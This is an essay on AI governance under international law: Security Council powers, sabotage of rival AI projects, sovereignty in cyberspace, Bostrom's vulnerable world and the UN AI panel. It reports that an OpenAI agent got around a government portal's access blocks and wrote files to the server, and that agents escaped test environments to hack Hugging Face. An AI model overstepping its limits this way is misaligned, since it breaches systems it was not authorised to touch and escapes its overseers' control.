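The Council could fairly easily find under Article 39 that AI is a threat to the peace. If Ebola and terrorist financing can be such threats, so can a technology that might help people make biological weapons. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France made much the same case to the Council in September 2026, arguing that AI spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that many UN members doubt that the Council should have any part in AI governance.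 Their doubts would matter politically, but under Article 39 the Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace.

Article 27 would then require nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and the resolution would almost certainly fail. At the September meeting the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A binding duty to license American companies would be a clear example of that. China might also object, especially if the tests came from American laboratories or required it to reveal how much computing power it had.

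If both powers let the resolution through, Article 25 would make it binding on all UN members, including any that had abstained or voted against it. But the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a resolution binds depends on its language and context, so this one would need to "decide" that states must act, rather than "call upon" them to act. It would bind governments, not companies. A 1945 American law lets the president carry out Council sanctions against foreign countries by executive order, but licensing AI training inside the United States would probably need an act of Congress.

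Article 41 lists trade and communications bans as examples of what the Council can order. Licensing isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the Council relied on its general Chapter VII powers for Resolutions 1373 and 1540. Punishing a state that ignored a licensing order would be a bigger problem, because the Council would need a second resolution to impose sanctions, and any permanent member could veto it.

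The Iran deal offers a way round the veto. Under its "snapback" clause, old sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. The clause is a modern version of Baruch's idea of fixing the penalty in advance. In 2025 the sanctions came back as designed, but Russia and China denied that they had come back lawfully, and a year later they got rid of the monitors.

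The last obstacle is Article 2(7), which protects domestic matters. It makes an exception for "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII, but a government could reasonably argue that a general law is not an enforcement measure. That argument has not stopped the Council from passing such laws since 2001. The Council could also reply that training a model is not essentially domestic when the model's effects cross borders.

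Even if the Council passed a resolution, the computing threshold in it would need to be lowered from time to time. The Council could let a committee do this, but its committees normally decide by consensus, so any member could block a change, including the ten that have no veto in the Council itself. A two-thirds vote like the Montreal Protocol's would be much faster.

A narrower resolution has a better chance of being adopted. It could follow Resolution 1540 and require states to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing or misusing advanced models. The United States and China would both gain from that. Neither would have to limit its own developers, which makes the resolution easier to accept but also means it would do little to govern frontier AI development.

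### Whether the veto is a flaw

The veto can look like the flaw in this system. The two countries with the strongest AI developers can use it to exempt themselves from any rule, and they could in principle join to impose one on the other 191 members. Most people would object to a licensing law that the two largest companies in an industry could repeal.

The opposite view is that removing the veto would change nothing, because the veto only shows in advance which rules would fail. If the Council could outvote the United States and order it to license its AI companies, somebody would still have to make it comply, and the only state with comparable power is its main rival. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and the Council's action in Korea, taken while the Soviet Union was absent, ended with UN troops fighting China. Wallace and Lippmann made much the same argument about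 Baruch's plan.

The second view seems right that adopting an AI rule requires American and Chinese consent, but it doesn't justify all the veto power the Charter grants. It doesn't explain why France, the United Kingdom or Russia should be able to block a rule that the United States and China had agreed on, and a country that came to lead in AI without a permanent seat would have no veto. Nor does it justify a veto over monitoring, which the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency managed without in the case of North Korea. The United States and China could accept limits on AI first and let the Council extend them to others, while leaving monitoring to a body where neither could block a finding.

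### Attacks on a rival's AI project

Without an agreement, a state that fears a rival's AI project might try to stop it by force or sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang base a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this possibility. They argue that if one state tries to build AI far beyond human ability, which could give it power over all the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state knows this, none should make the attempt.

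"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalating series of responses to a rival's AI project, from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally physical strikes on the data centres. It says that states largely face these threats already, and suggests making the situation more stable by stating the steps of escalation clearly, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. Much of this is a prediction about what frightened governments will do, and it could be correct even if their conduct is illegal.

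Article 2(4) forbids the use of force, and bombing a data centre is a use of force against the state where it stands, even if a private company owns it. Sabotage by computer can also be a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to international law in cyberspace, reports agreement that Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force, but disagreement over whether it was serious enough to count as an "armed attack". A program that ruined thousands of AI chips would be similar, but one that spoiled a training run and left the chips intact would be much harder to classify.

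Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it. A government that published a policy of using the force at the top of the ladder could therefore break the Charter before it attacked anything.

The only defences are authorisation by the Council and self-defence under Article 51. A veto would block authorisation if the target belonged to China or the United States. The text of Article 51 requires an armed attack to have occurred, but many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for acting early, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, is that the need must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate.

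Supporters of strikes could reply that a threat from advanced AI will never look imminent in this sense. Once the rival has the system it may be too late to resist, so the last chance to act would come during training. Some lawyers accept a "last window of opportunity" test. But that test still requires the attacker to have good evidence that the other side intends to attack, not merely that it soon could. A company training a model to sell to businesses is not evidence of that intent, even if the model would be formidable in a war.

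The closest precedent for a strike on a rival's AI project is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981, which Israel called self-defence. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter. It did not condemn the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 or the attack of February 2026, but the United States could have vetoed any condemnation, so the Council's silence doesn't show that the law has changed. A state with a veto could therefore strike a rival's AI project and face no penalty from the Council.

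Most critics of the strategy have asked whether it would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for the RAND Corporation in 2025, doubted that governments could tell when a rival had crossed the line or be confident of stopping it. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued that year that signs such as chip purchases and electricity use can fail to reveal an advance in methods, or suggest one that hasn't happened. In nuclear deterrence, each side can see missiles in flight, but here each would have to guess what was on a rival's computers. This uncertainty is also a legal weakness, because a state would need to show what its rival was building to show that a strike was necessary.

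### When an AI agent crosses a border

So far the law has concerned states that mean to cause harm. On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed a case in which nobody meant any harm. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. When a government statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks, accessed non-public files and wrote files to the server. This seems to be the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government's website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

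The agent gained access on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, and waited another 30 days to tell the Australian government, according to the timeline in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). The company later apologised and admitted it should have given notice sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

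Whether the United States owes Australia anything is a separate question. A state is responsible for what its own officials and agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. It is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct or later adopted it as its own. Nobody has suggested that the US government asked for these statistics. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* adds that responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, but an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

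The other route is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care that people do not use one's territory to harm other states. It goes back to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not need to find that Albania had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

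Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies to computers. Kenny (2023) argues that it does not yet, because states at the UN have agreed only on a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and too few of them treat it as binding law. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) argue in *The Attribution of Omissions* that if the duty exists, blaming a state for breaching it is simpler than governments seem to think, because the failure to act is the state's own conduct. Just Security says only that states "arguably" owe such care over AI agents, which fairly describes the law.

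Australia would have a weak claim even if the duty were binding. There is no public evidence that the US government knew about the intrusion in June, and the exposure of some health statistics and file names may not be serious enough. A state harmed by a future incident could have a stronger claim. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After two such incidents, a government can't easily call a third unforeseeable. If it still hadn't required companies to contain their agents and report escapes promptly, the injured state could point to that failure.

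For now, Australia's practical remedy is against the company. Albanese said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). A large country with its own courts and a market that the company values can make that threat, but a small one might struggle to get an answer from the company.

### Whether sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace

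If a government had sent the agent, Australia would have had to show which rule that government broke. The obvious candidate is sovereignty, but states disagree about whether it is a binding rule in cyberspace or only a principle behind other rules. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts their positions into three camps.

France and the 55 members of the African Union hold that unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, whatever its effects. Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a binding rule, but find a violation only if the intrusion causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental work. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and relies on the principle of non-intervention, which forbids only coercion. The United States has avoided taking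 a clear position. Both countries' intelligence agencies regularly enter foreign networks, and a strict rule would make much of that work illegal.

The first camp would consider the Australian intrusion unlawful if a state had carried it out. The second would argue over whether a statistics portal is governmental enough. Under the British test, there would probably be no violation, because nobody forced Australia to do anything.

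Kurosaki argues that AI makes these gaps harmful to the countries that wanted them. A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original working, so there is no damage, loss of function or coercion, but the victim has lost control of a very valuable capability. Poisoning the training data is worse in one respect, because the fault may not appear for months or years. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned part of the data behind major models for as little as $60. A state that can't call such an operation unlawful also can't take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be illegal but that international law allows against a wrongdoer. It can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

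Kurosaki believes that the law is moving towards the French and African position, but that may be too optimistic. Customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and the most capable states still spy on one another. China and Russia both champion sovereignty in cyberspace, while other governments accuse them of large-scale hacking. Kurosaki replies, following the International Court of Justice, that a state that breaks a rule and denies doing so weakens it less than a state that claims a right to break it. But this reply applies only if the rule already exists, and the United States, whose practice matters a great deal here, has not accepted it.

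The United States also has a reason not to support a strict rule. Such a rule would help protect American model weights from Chinese spies, but it would also forbid American spies from entering Chinese laboratories' networks. Without inspectors, this kind of spying may be one of the few ways to learn what a rival is training. The first rung of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder depends on it, and so would any AI agreement that each side had to verify for itself.

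## 1957 to 2026: the argument that sovereign states cannot contain some technologies

Governments could in principle agree on better rules about sabotage, spying and AI agents that escape their tests. Some pessimists argue that no rules between independent states would be enough, because some technologies are so destructive, or spread so easily, that a world of sovereign states will eventually fail to contain one of them. If they are right, neither the Westphalian model nor a Charter system that exempts its strongest members could cope with such a technology.

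### Herz and the state's hard shell

The political scientist John Herz made an early version of this argument about nuclear weapons in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He wrote that the meaning and function of the sovereign nation-state, the "basic protective unit" of politics, had become doubtful. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains his reasoning, drawing mainly on a book Herz published in 1959.

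Herz held that a state's military defences formed a "hard shell" around its territory. A ruler could make law and keep order behind this shell without interference, so the legal right to exclude outsiders depended on the military ability to do so. Herz found the idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who held that a sovereign can compel his subjects but others can compel him only by war. The principle of non-intervention developed in the same period. Herz noted that Grotius, writing during the wars of religion, had allowed a ruler to intervene to defend another ruler's oppressed subjects, while Pufendorf rejected this barely fifty years later.

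Economic blockade, propaganda and air raids had already weakened the protection that borders gave states by 1945, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. A government could now lose its cities even with its army intact and its borders closed. Herz saw no easy escape because of what he called the "security dilemma", in which a state that arms itself to feel safer frightens its neighbours into arming too. In *Beyond Deterrence*, Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) count him among the "nuclear realists", a group that included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and thought that an order dominated by states was bound to end in a great-power nuclear war. Even so, Herz conceded in the late 1950s that deterrence had worked up to then.

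According to the journal that published *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas in it. He had come to see signs of a "new territoriality", one of which was that long-range missiles had reduced the superpowers' need for bases on other countries' soil. But he feared that it was almost too late for territoriality to recover, and Stirk reports that the alternative he had in mind was "genuine, raw chaos", not a government above the states.

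Herz was right that states could no longer defend their territory against a nuclear attack, but wrong, as he partly admitted, to conclude that they were losing their function. A government that can't stop a missile can still threaten to retaliate, and it still runs the courts and the police. Deterrence works, however, only against an attacker that the victim can identify and that wants to survive. Rival governments fit that description fairly well, but an AI agent that no one meant to release does not, nor does a criminal group that hides its part in an attack.

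The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026) makes a similar case about cheap drones guided by AI. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine hit bombers as far away as Siberia with drones it had smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks. Its engineers had trained the drones to recognise the aircraft using photographs of one in a museum. Twelve days later Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before its bombers arrived. The article predicts, as a thought experiment, that weak states will lose control of some of their territory to anyone who can master such weapons, while strong states will survive by using AI to watch their own citizens. Its evidence supports only part of this prediction. Governments with good intelligence carried out both attacks, so the attacks show little about what a small group could do alone.

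### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the worry from one weapon to technology in general. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that appeared in a journal in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world government, a world dictatorship or a machine too powerful for anyone to resist would each be a singleton. A moral code could also be one if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

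These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, each state may build a weapon it would prefer nobody had, because it can't trust the others. A singleton could stop the race.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and international organisations. The period since 1945 fits that trend badly, because decolonisation greatly increased the number of sovereign states. International organisations multiplied too, but none can make a great power do something it is determined not to do.

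### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explains why people might want such an authority whether or not history is heading towards one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, no government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials.

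The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

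- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many actors follow their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

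Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone judges the technology worth using, and everyone is wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution from all who have the technology |
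| 1 | Individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance that makes every state regulate |

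AI could plausibly fit any row. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be close to the easy bomb. Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might give powerful states a reason to do something devastating. In one of his hypothetical examples, physicists in 1945 find a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. The Americans would want to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. An AI company is in much the same position if it believes that its next model carries a small risk of catastrophe and that its rivals will build one anyway.

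### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks stopping technological development everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, though it makes sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little against a weapon that is easy to make. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one such person could be enough. The other two remedies are better policing and stronger global governance, which he thinks would together protect against most vulnerabilities.

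Bostrom illustrates the policing with a deliberately extreme example, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Bostrom does not recommend building it. He says he left most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance out of the paper, and that the overall balance remains to be judged.

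The argument is therefore conditional, and it supports something narrower than world government. Bostrom asks for institutions that can reliably settle disputes where failure would devastate civilisation. They would not need any say over taxes, schools or ordinary trade. A treaty body that controlled one dangerous technology, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy, would meet part of this need and leave states sovereign in everything else.

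The extent to which sovereignty is an obstacle also depends on the danger. Almost every government wants to stop its own citizens from destroying cities, so for a weapon that individuals can use, the usual problem is weak policing. Resolution 1540 already orders states to do some of this policing, and outside help could improve it. Sovereignty gets in the way when a government refuses to act, or when governments themselves are the danger. The Charter system fails if those dangerous governments have a veto.

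Bostrom's point about timing applies especially to AI. A government might prefer to wait for a clear danger before giving up any independence, but it could then have very little time before it needs the institution. The Cold War powers lived with an obvious threat of annihilation for decades and agreed on only limited disarmament, and governments may have less time than that to respond to AI.

### Why the number of capable actors matters

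Bostrom observes that if only one in a million of those able to launch a devastating attack would choose to do it, the risk of such an attack is small when a handful of actors have that ability but large when millions do.

Suppose that each state able to build a certain system has a 0.1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. If *n* states can build it, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

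| Capable states | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 9 (the number with nuclear weapons) | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 193 (all UN members) | 17.6% | 85.5% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, so only the comparison matters. For 193 states to be as safe as two, each would have to be nearly a hundred times more careful.

The illustration assumes that states fail independently, but states that copied the same flawed model or safety method would tend to fail together. If either all of them failed or none did, the yearly chance of disaster would be 0.1% however many there were, although the disaster would strike everywhere at once. Rivalry can raise the risk, because two powers in a race may both neglect safety. If each ran a risk of about 9% a year, the pair would be as dangerous as 193 careful states. Reducing the number of capable states therefore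 helps only if the remaining ones don't become much more reckless. The illustration also assumes that every state has the same risk, but a single badly run programme might account for most of the total.

As a technology gets cheaper, more actors can acquire it. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), expects any expensive AI capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. Few governments would spend $1 billion on an AI model, but every government could afford $1 million, as could many companies and some criminal gangs.

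At that point, counting states would miss most of the danger. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a population of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. Few of them would have the skill or patience to use a dangerous model, but an AI that supplied the skill would remove one of their main obstacles.

A limit on frontier AI would not stop this spread, but it could allow time to prepare. Frontier developers see each dangerous capability before most other people have it, and they could use the interval to repair software or improve the detection of new diseases. The value of a two- or three-year delay depends on whether defence can catch up in that time. It probably can for some threats, such as software flaws, which disappear once everyone has installed the repair. Defending against a new pathogen may take longer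 because it may require a vaccine, factories to make it and people willing to take it.

### Companies with the powers of states

Another objection to relying on sovereign states is that they no longer hold the power that matters. The American political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the largest technology companies had begun to rival governments. He pointed to decisions the companies made themselves after the attack on the US Capitol that January. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

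In 2023 Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, extended the argument to AI. They wrote that big technology firms had in effect become "independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they had created. If so, a treaty among governments would leave out some of the parties whose consent matters most.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, reply that technology companies are not replacing states, because public and private power depend on each other. They describe governments as seeking sovereignty *over* AI by regulating the companies and, at the same time, sovereignty *through* AI by using what the companies build. The European Union's Digital Services Act is an example of both, since it asserts authority over mostly foreign platforms and relies on them to help carry out its rules. Palantir and the Israeli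 spyware maker NSO Group sell tools that make governments more powerful.

Besides direct pressure such as lobbying, Srivastava and Bullock describe structural and discursive power. A company has structural power when others can't easily do without it, as with the few firms that can afford the computing for the best models. It has discursive power when it shapes what people want or regard as normal, for example by making constant surveillance of a neighbourhood seem like ordinary caution. Governments have both kinds too. The United States uses its position in the chip industry against China, and any government can use AI to produce propaganda tailored to each reader. These examples show convincingly that companies and states need each other, but not which would prevail in a serious conflict.

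The New Atlantis presents the Hudson's Bay Company as a model for regions where states fail. The company governed large parts of North America, where it raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with indigenous peoples. But its authority came from a grant by the British Empire, and the East India Companies that Vergerio describes likewise depended on charters from their governments. All of these companies remained subject to their states at home, even though they were powerful in distant territories.

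The same distinction applies to AI. The United States or China can arrest a company's managers, seize its data centres or cut off its chips, and no AI company can do anything comparable in return. A small state dealing with a foreign developer lacks these powers, so Bremmer's description is close to the truth for much of the world. Companies can also withhold information from governments, as OpenAI did for a month after it discovered the Australian break-in. A treaty could still constrain the leading companies if the United States and China both wanted it to, but officials would need a way to find out what the companies were doing.

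### The first AI project as a world government

A newer argument is that sovereignty could end because one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone has to decide whose wishes the AI follows. If developers know how to make an AI do what they intend, the final say belongs by default to whoever governs the project.
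2. The AI then speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has systems far beyond human ability. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
3. With those systems, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers and prevent anyone else from catching up.
4. From then on, other governments have only as much power as the project chooses to leave them. It has become a world government in fact, even if nobody planned one.

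Forethought presents this note as unfinished work and the scenario as one of several. Progress might instead hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up, or the AI might escape human control. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without suppliers and partners.

It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Other countries could check a government's project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips until they received a copy of the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to check, since it would have more force and might control the whole chip supply chain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies to a single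 government, because its members could restrain one that turned authoritarian, though their combined strength would also make the project more dangerous to everyone outside it.

METR's measurements help show how much the argument depends on AI progress accelerating. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. That is a real disadvantage, but probably not enough to let the leader disarm a nuclear power. If AI research sped up until the doubling time was one month, the same six-month gap would leave the rival handling tasks only 1/64 as long. Task length is only a rough measure of power, however, and most of METR's tasks involve software. So far two companies in the same city have the leading models, and a project would still need factories and raw materials to build an army. The scenario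 is possible, and a government would be unwise to ignore it, but nothing by late 2026 shows that being first would be enough.

Policies that reduce the danger of one dominant AI project can increase the danger of too many capable actors, and vice versa. *AI World Order* (2025) describes AI as centralising and decentralising power at the same time. Both can happen because a few developers hold the newest capabilities while older capabilities spread. Restricting the best chips to very few actors reduces the number who could cause a disaster, but it also helps whichever of them wants to dominate the rest. Publishing every model would prevent a monopoly but give everybody access to each dangerous capability.

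### The case for many sovereigns

The main argument for keeping many sovereign states is that a single authority might turn out badly, with nobody left to correct it. Bostrom raises this objection to his own proposal: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, other states can overtake it and may even intervene, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. The subjects of a bad world government would have none of these remedies. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let such a regime last forever. AI that could monitor everyone would remove a traditional limit on tyranny, the ruler's need for many helpers, some of whom may refuse.

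The objection is older than AI. In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. Herz had similar doubts in 1939, nearly two decades before he wrote about nuclear weapons. He warned that if one power subdued all the others, the new society would still rest on domination, and some people would prefer the existing anarchy. But with Europe close to war, he also understood why Hobbes had been willing to give all power to a single ruler.

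Separate states also allow for different values. People disagree about how far to let AI into schools, courts, medicine and friendship, and no experiment has yet settled who is right. If countries choose different rules, their citizens can live under rules closer to the ones they want, and everyone can learn from the results. A world authority might allow such variety, as a federal state does, but it could also stop allowing it.

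Accountability is harder to judge. Voters can remove a national government, but each would have far less influence over a world government elected by eight billion people. Forethought adds that global democracy might not stay democratic. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project. The survey is weak evidence about a world government, because someone who would welcome a strong leader at home might resent a foreign one. But it undermines the idea that sovereignty and accountability go together. Many governments are not accountable to their people, and non-intervention protects them as well as democracies.

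The argument for many sovereign states is strong when a mistake stays inside one country and the country survives it. A world with 193 regulators will probably find and fix a bad licensing law or a failed experiment with AI teachers faster than a world with one. The argument fails for a mistake that kills people everywhere, because well-run countries would suffer along with the one that caused it. For that small class of dangers, each additional independent decision-maker adds risk, as in the illustration. Governments could therefore accept common limits on a few AI capabilities and keep their independence in everything else. They would still have to decide which capabilities to limit, and a body with the power to enforce the limits might try to extend them to other capabilities.

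Ball, by contrast, doubts that central control is possible. He expects no system to achieve absolute control over AI, because AI capabilities spread too quickly to small developers whom governments can't easily see. He also notes that people with very different politics think no group should have such control. He thinks governance should aim for "a modicum of order", and that a central national regulator and international governance are both poorly suited to the period in which advanced AI arrives.

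Ball proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify frontier AI companies. A company could choose whether to join and which body to use. In return for meeting a higher standard of care, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and governments would oversee them to stop them from competing by being lax. They would examine the whole company rather than rely on a threshold based on model size, which soon goes out of date. Ball points out that the rules of the early 2020s would have missed some of the "reasoning" models, though these were plainly at the frontier.

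Such a system could help AI governance see what developers are building and act fast enough. Certifiers can hire specialists and rewrite their standards without waiting for a legislature, let alone for two-thirds of the UN's members. The system also fits with sovereignty, because each government would decide which certifiers to trust. But it is voluntary and depends on companies fearing lawsuits, which they have less reason to do in countries with weak courts. It would also leave the rivalry between governments unchanged. Certifiers authorised by Washington could not inspect a Chinese laboratory, so a certified American company would still not know what that laboratory was training.

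## 2023 to 2026: AI on the agenda of the United Nations

Ball's private certifiers would each answer to a national government. Since 2023 the UN has instead tried to bring every government into one discussion. It now has a panel of scientists who assess AI and a yearly conference on how to govern it, and the Security Council has met about it several times. Only the Security Council could order a government to do anything about AI, and it has not yet tried to.

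### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had no power to make decisions. The members served in a personal capacity, and one of the two chairs was a Google executive. Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, funded the body's work.

Its final report appeared in September 2024. The experts proposed a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's findings (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). They also proposed a fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power and training. They discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend creating one yet.

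That same month, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In the Compact, an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future, they promised both the panel and the dialogue. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it is not legally binding. It also has no appointed members and no budget of its own.

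Russia raised a dispute over sovereignty when the Pact came up for adoption, proposing an amendment that repeated the protection for domestic matters in Article 2(7) of the Charter. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The amendment came late and concerned the whole Pact, so the vote on it is weak evidence of what governments think about AI.

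### What resolution 79/325 set up

Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details. The Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN library record). The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates two bodies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their judgement.

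The Panel covers only non-military AI. It publishes one report a year and can add shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. It synthesizes existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to demand information from developers.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs each time, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they write a summary of the discussions. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Neither the summary nor the understandings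 would be binding. The Dialogue may not discuss military AI.

The UN Secretariat supports both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily as long as the contributions are public. An AI company could therefore help fund the scientists who assess its products.

### The vote on the Panel and the question of its independence

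The consensus of August 2025 lasted less than six months. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates. When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote.

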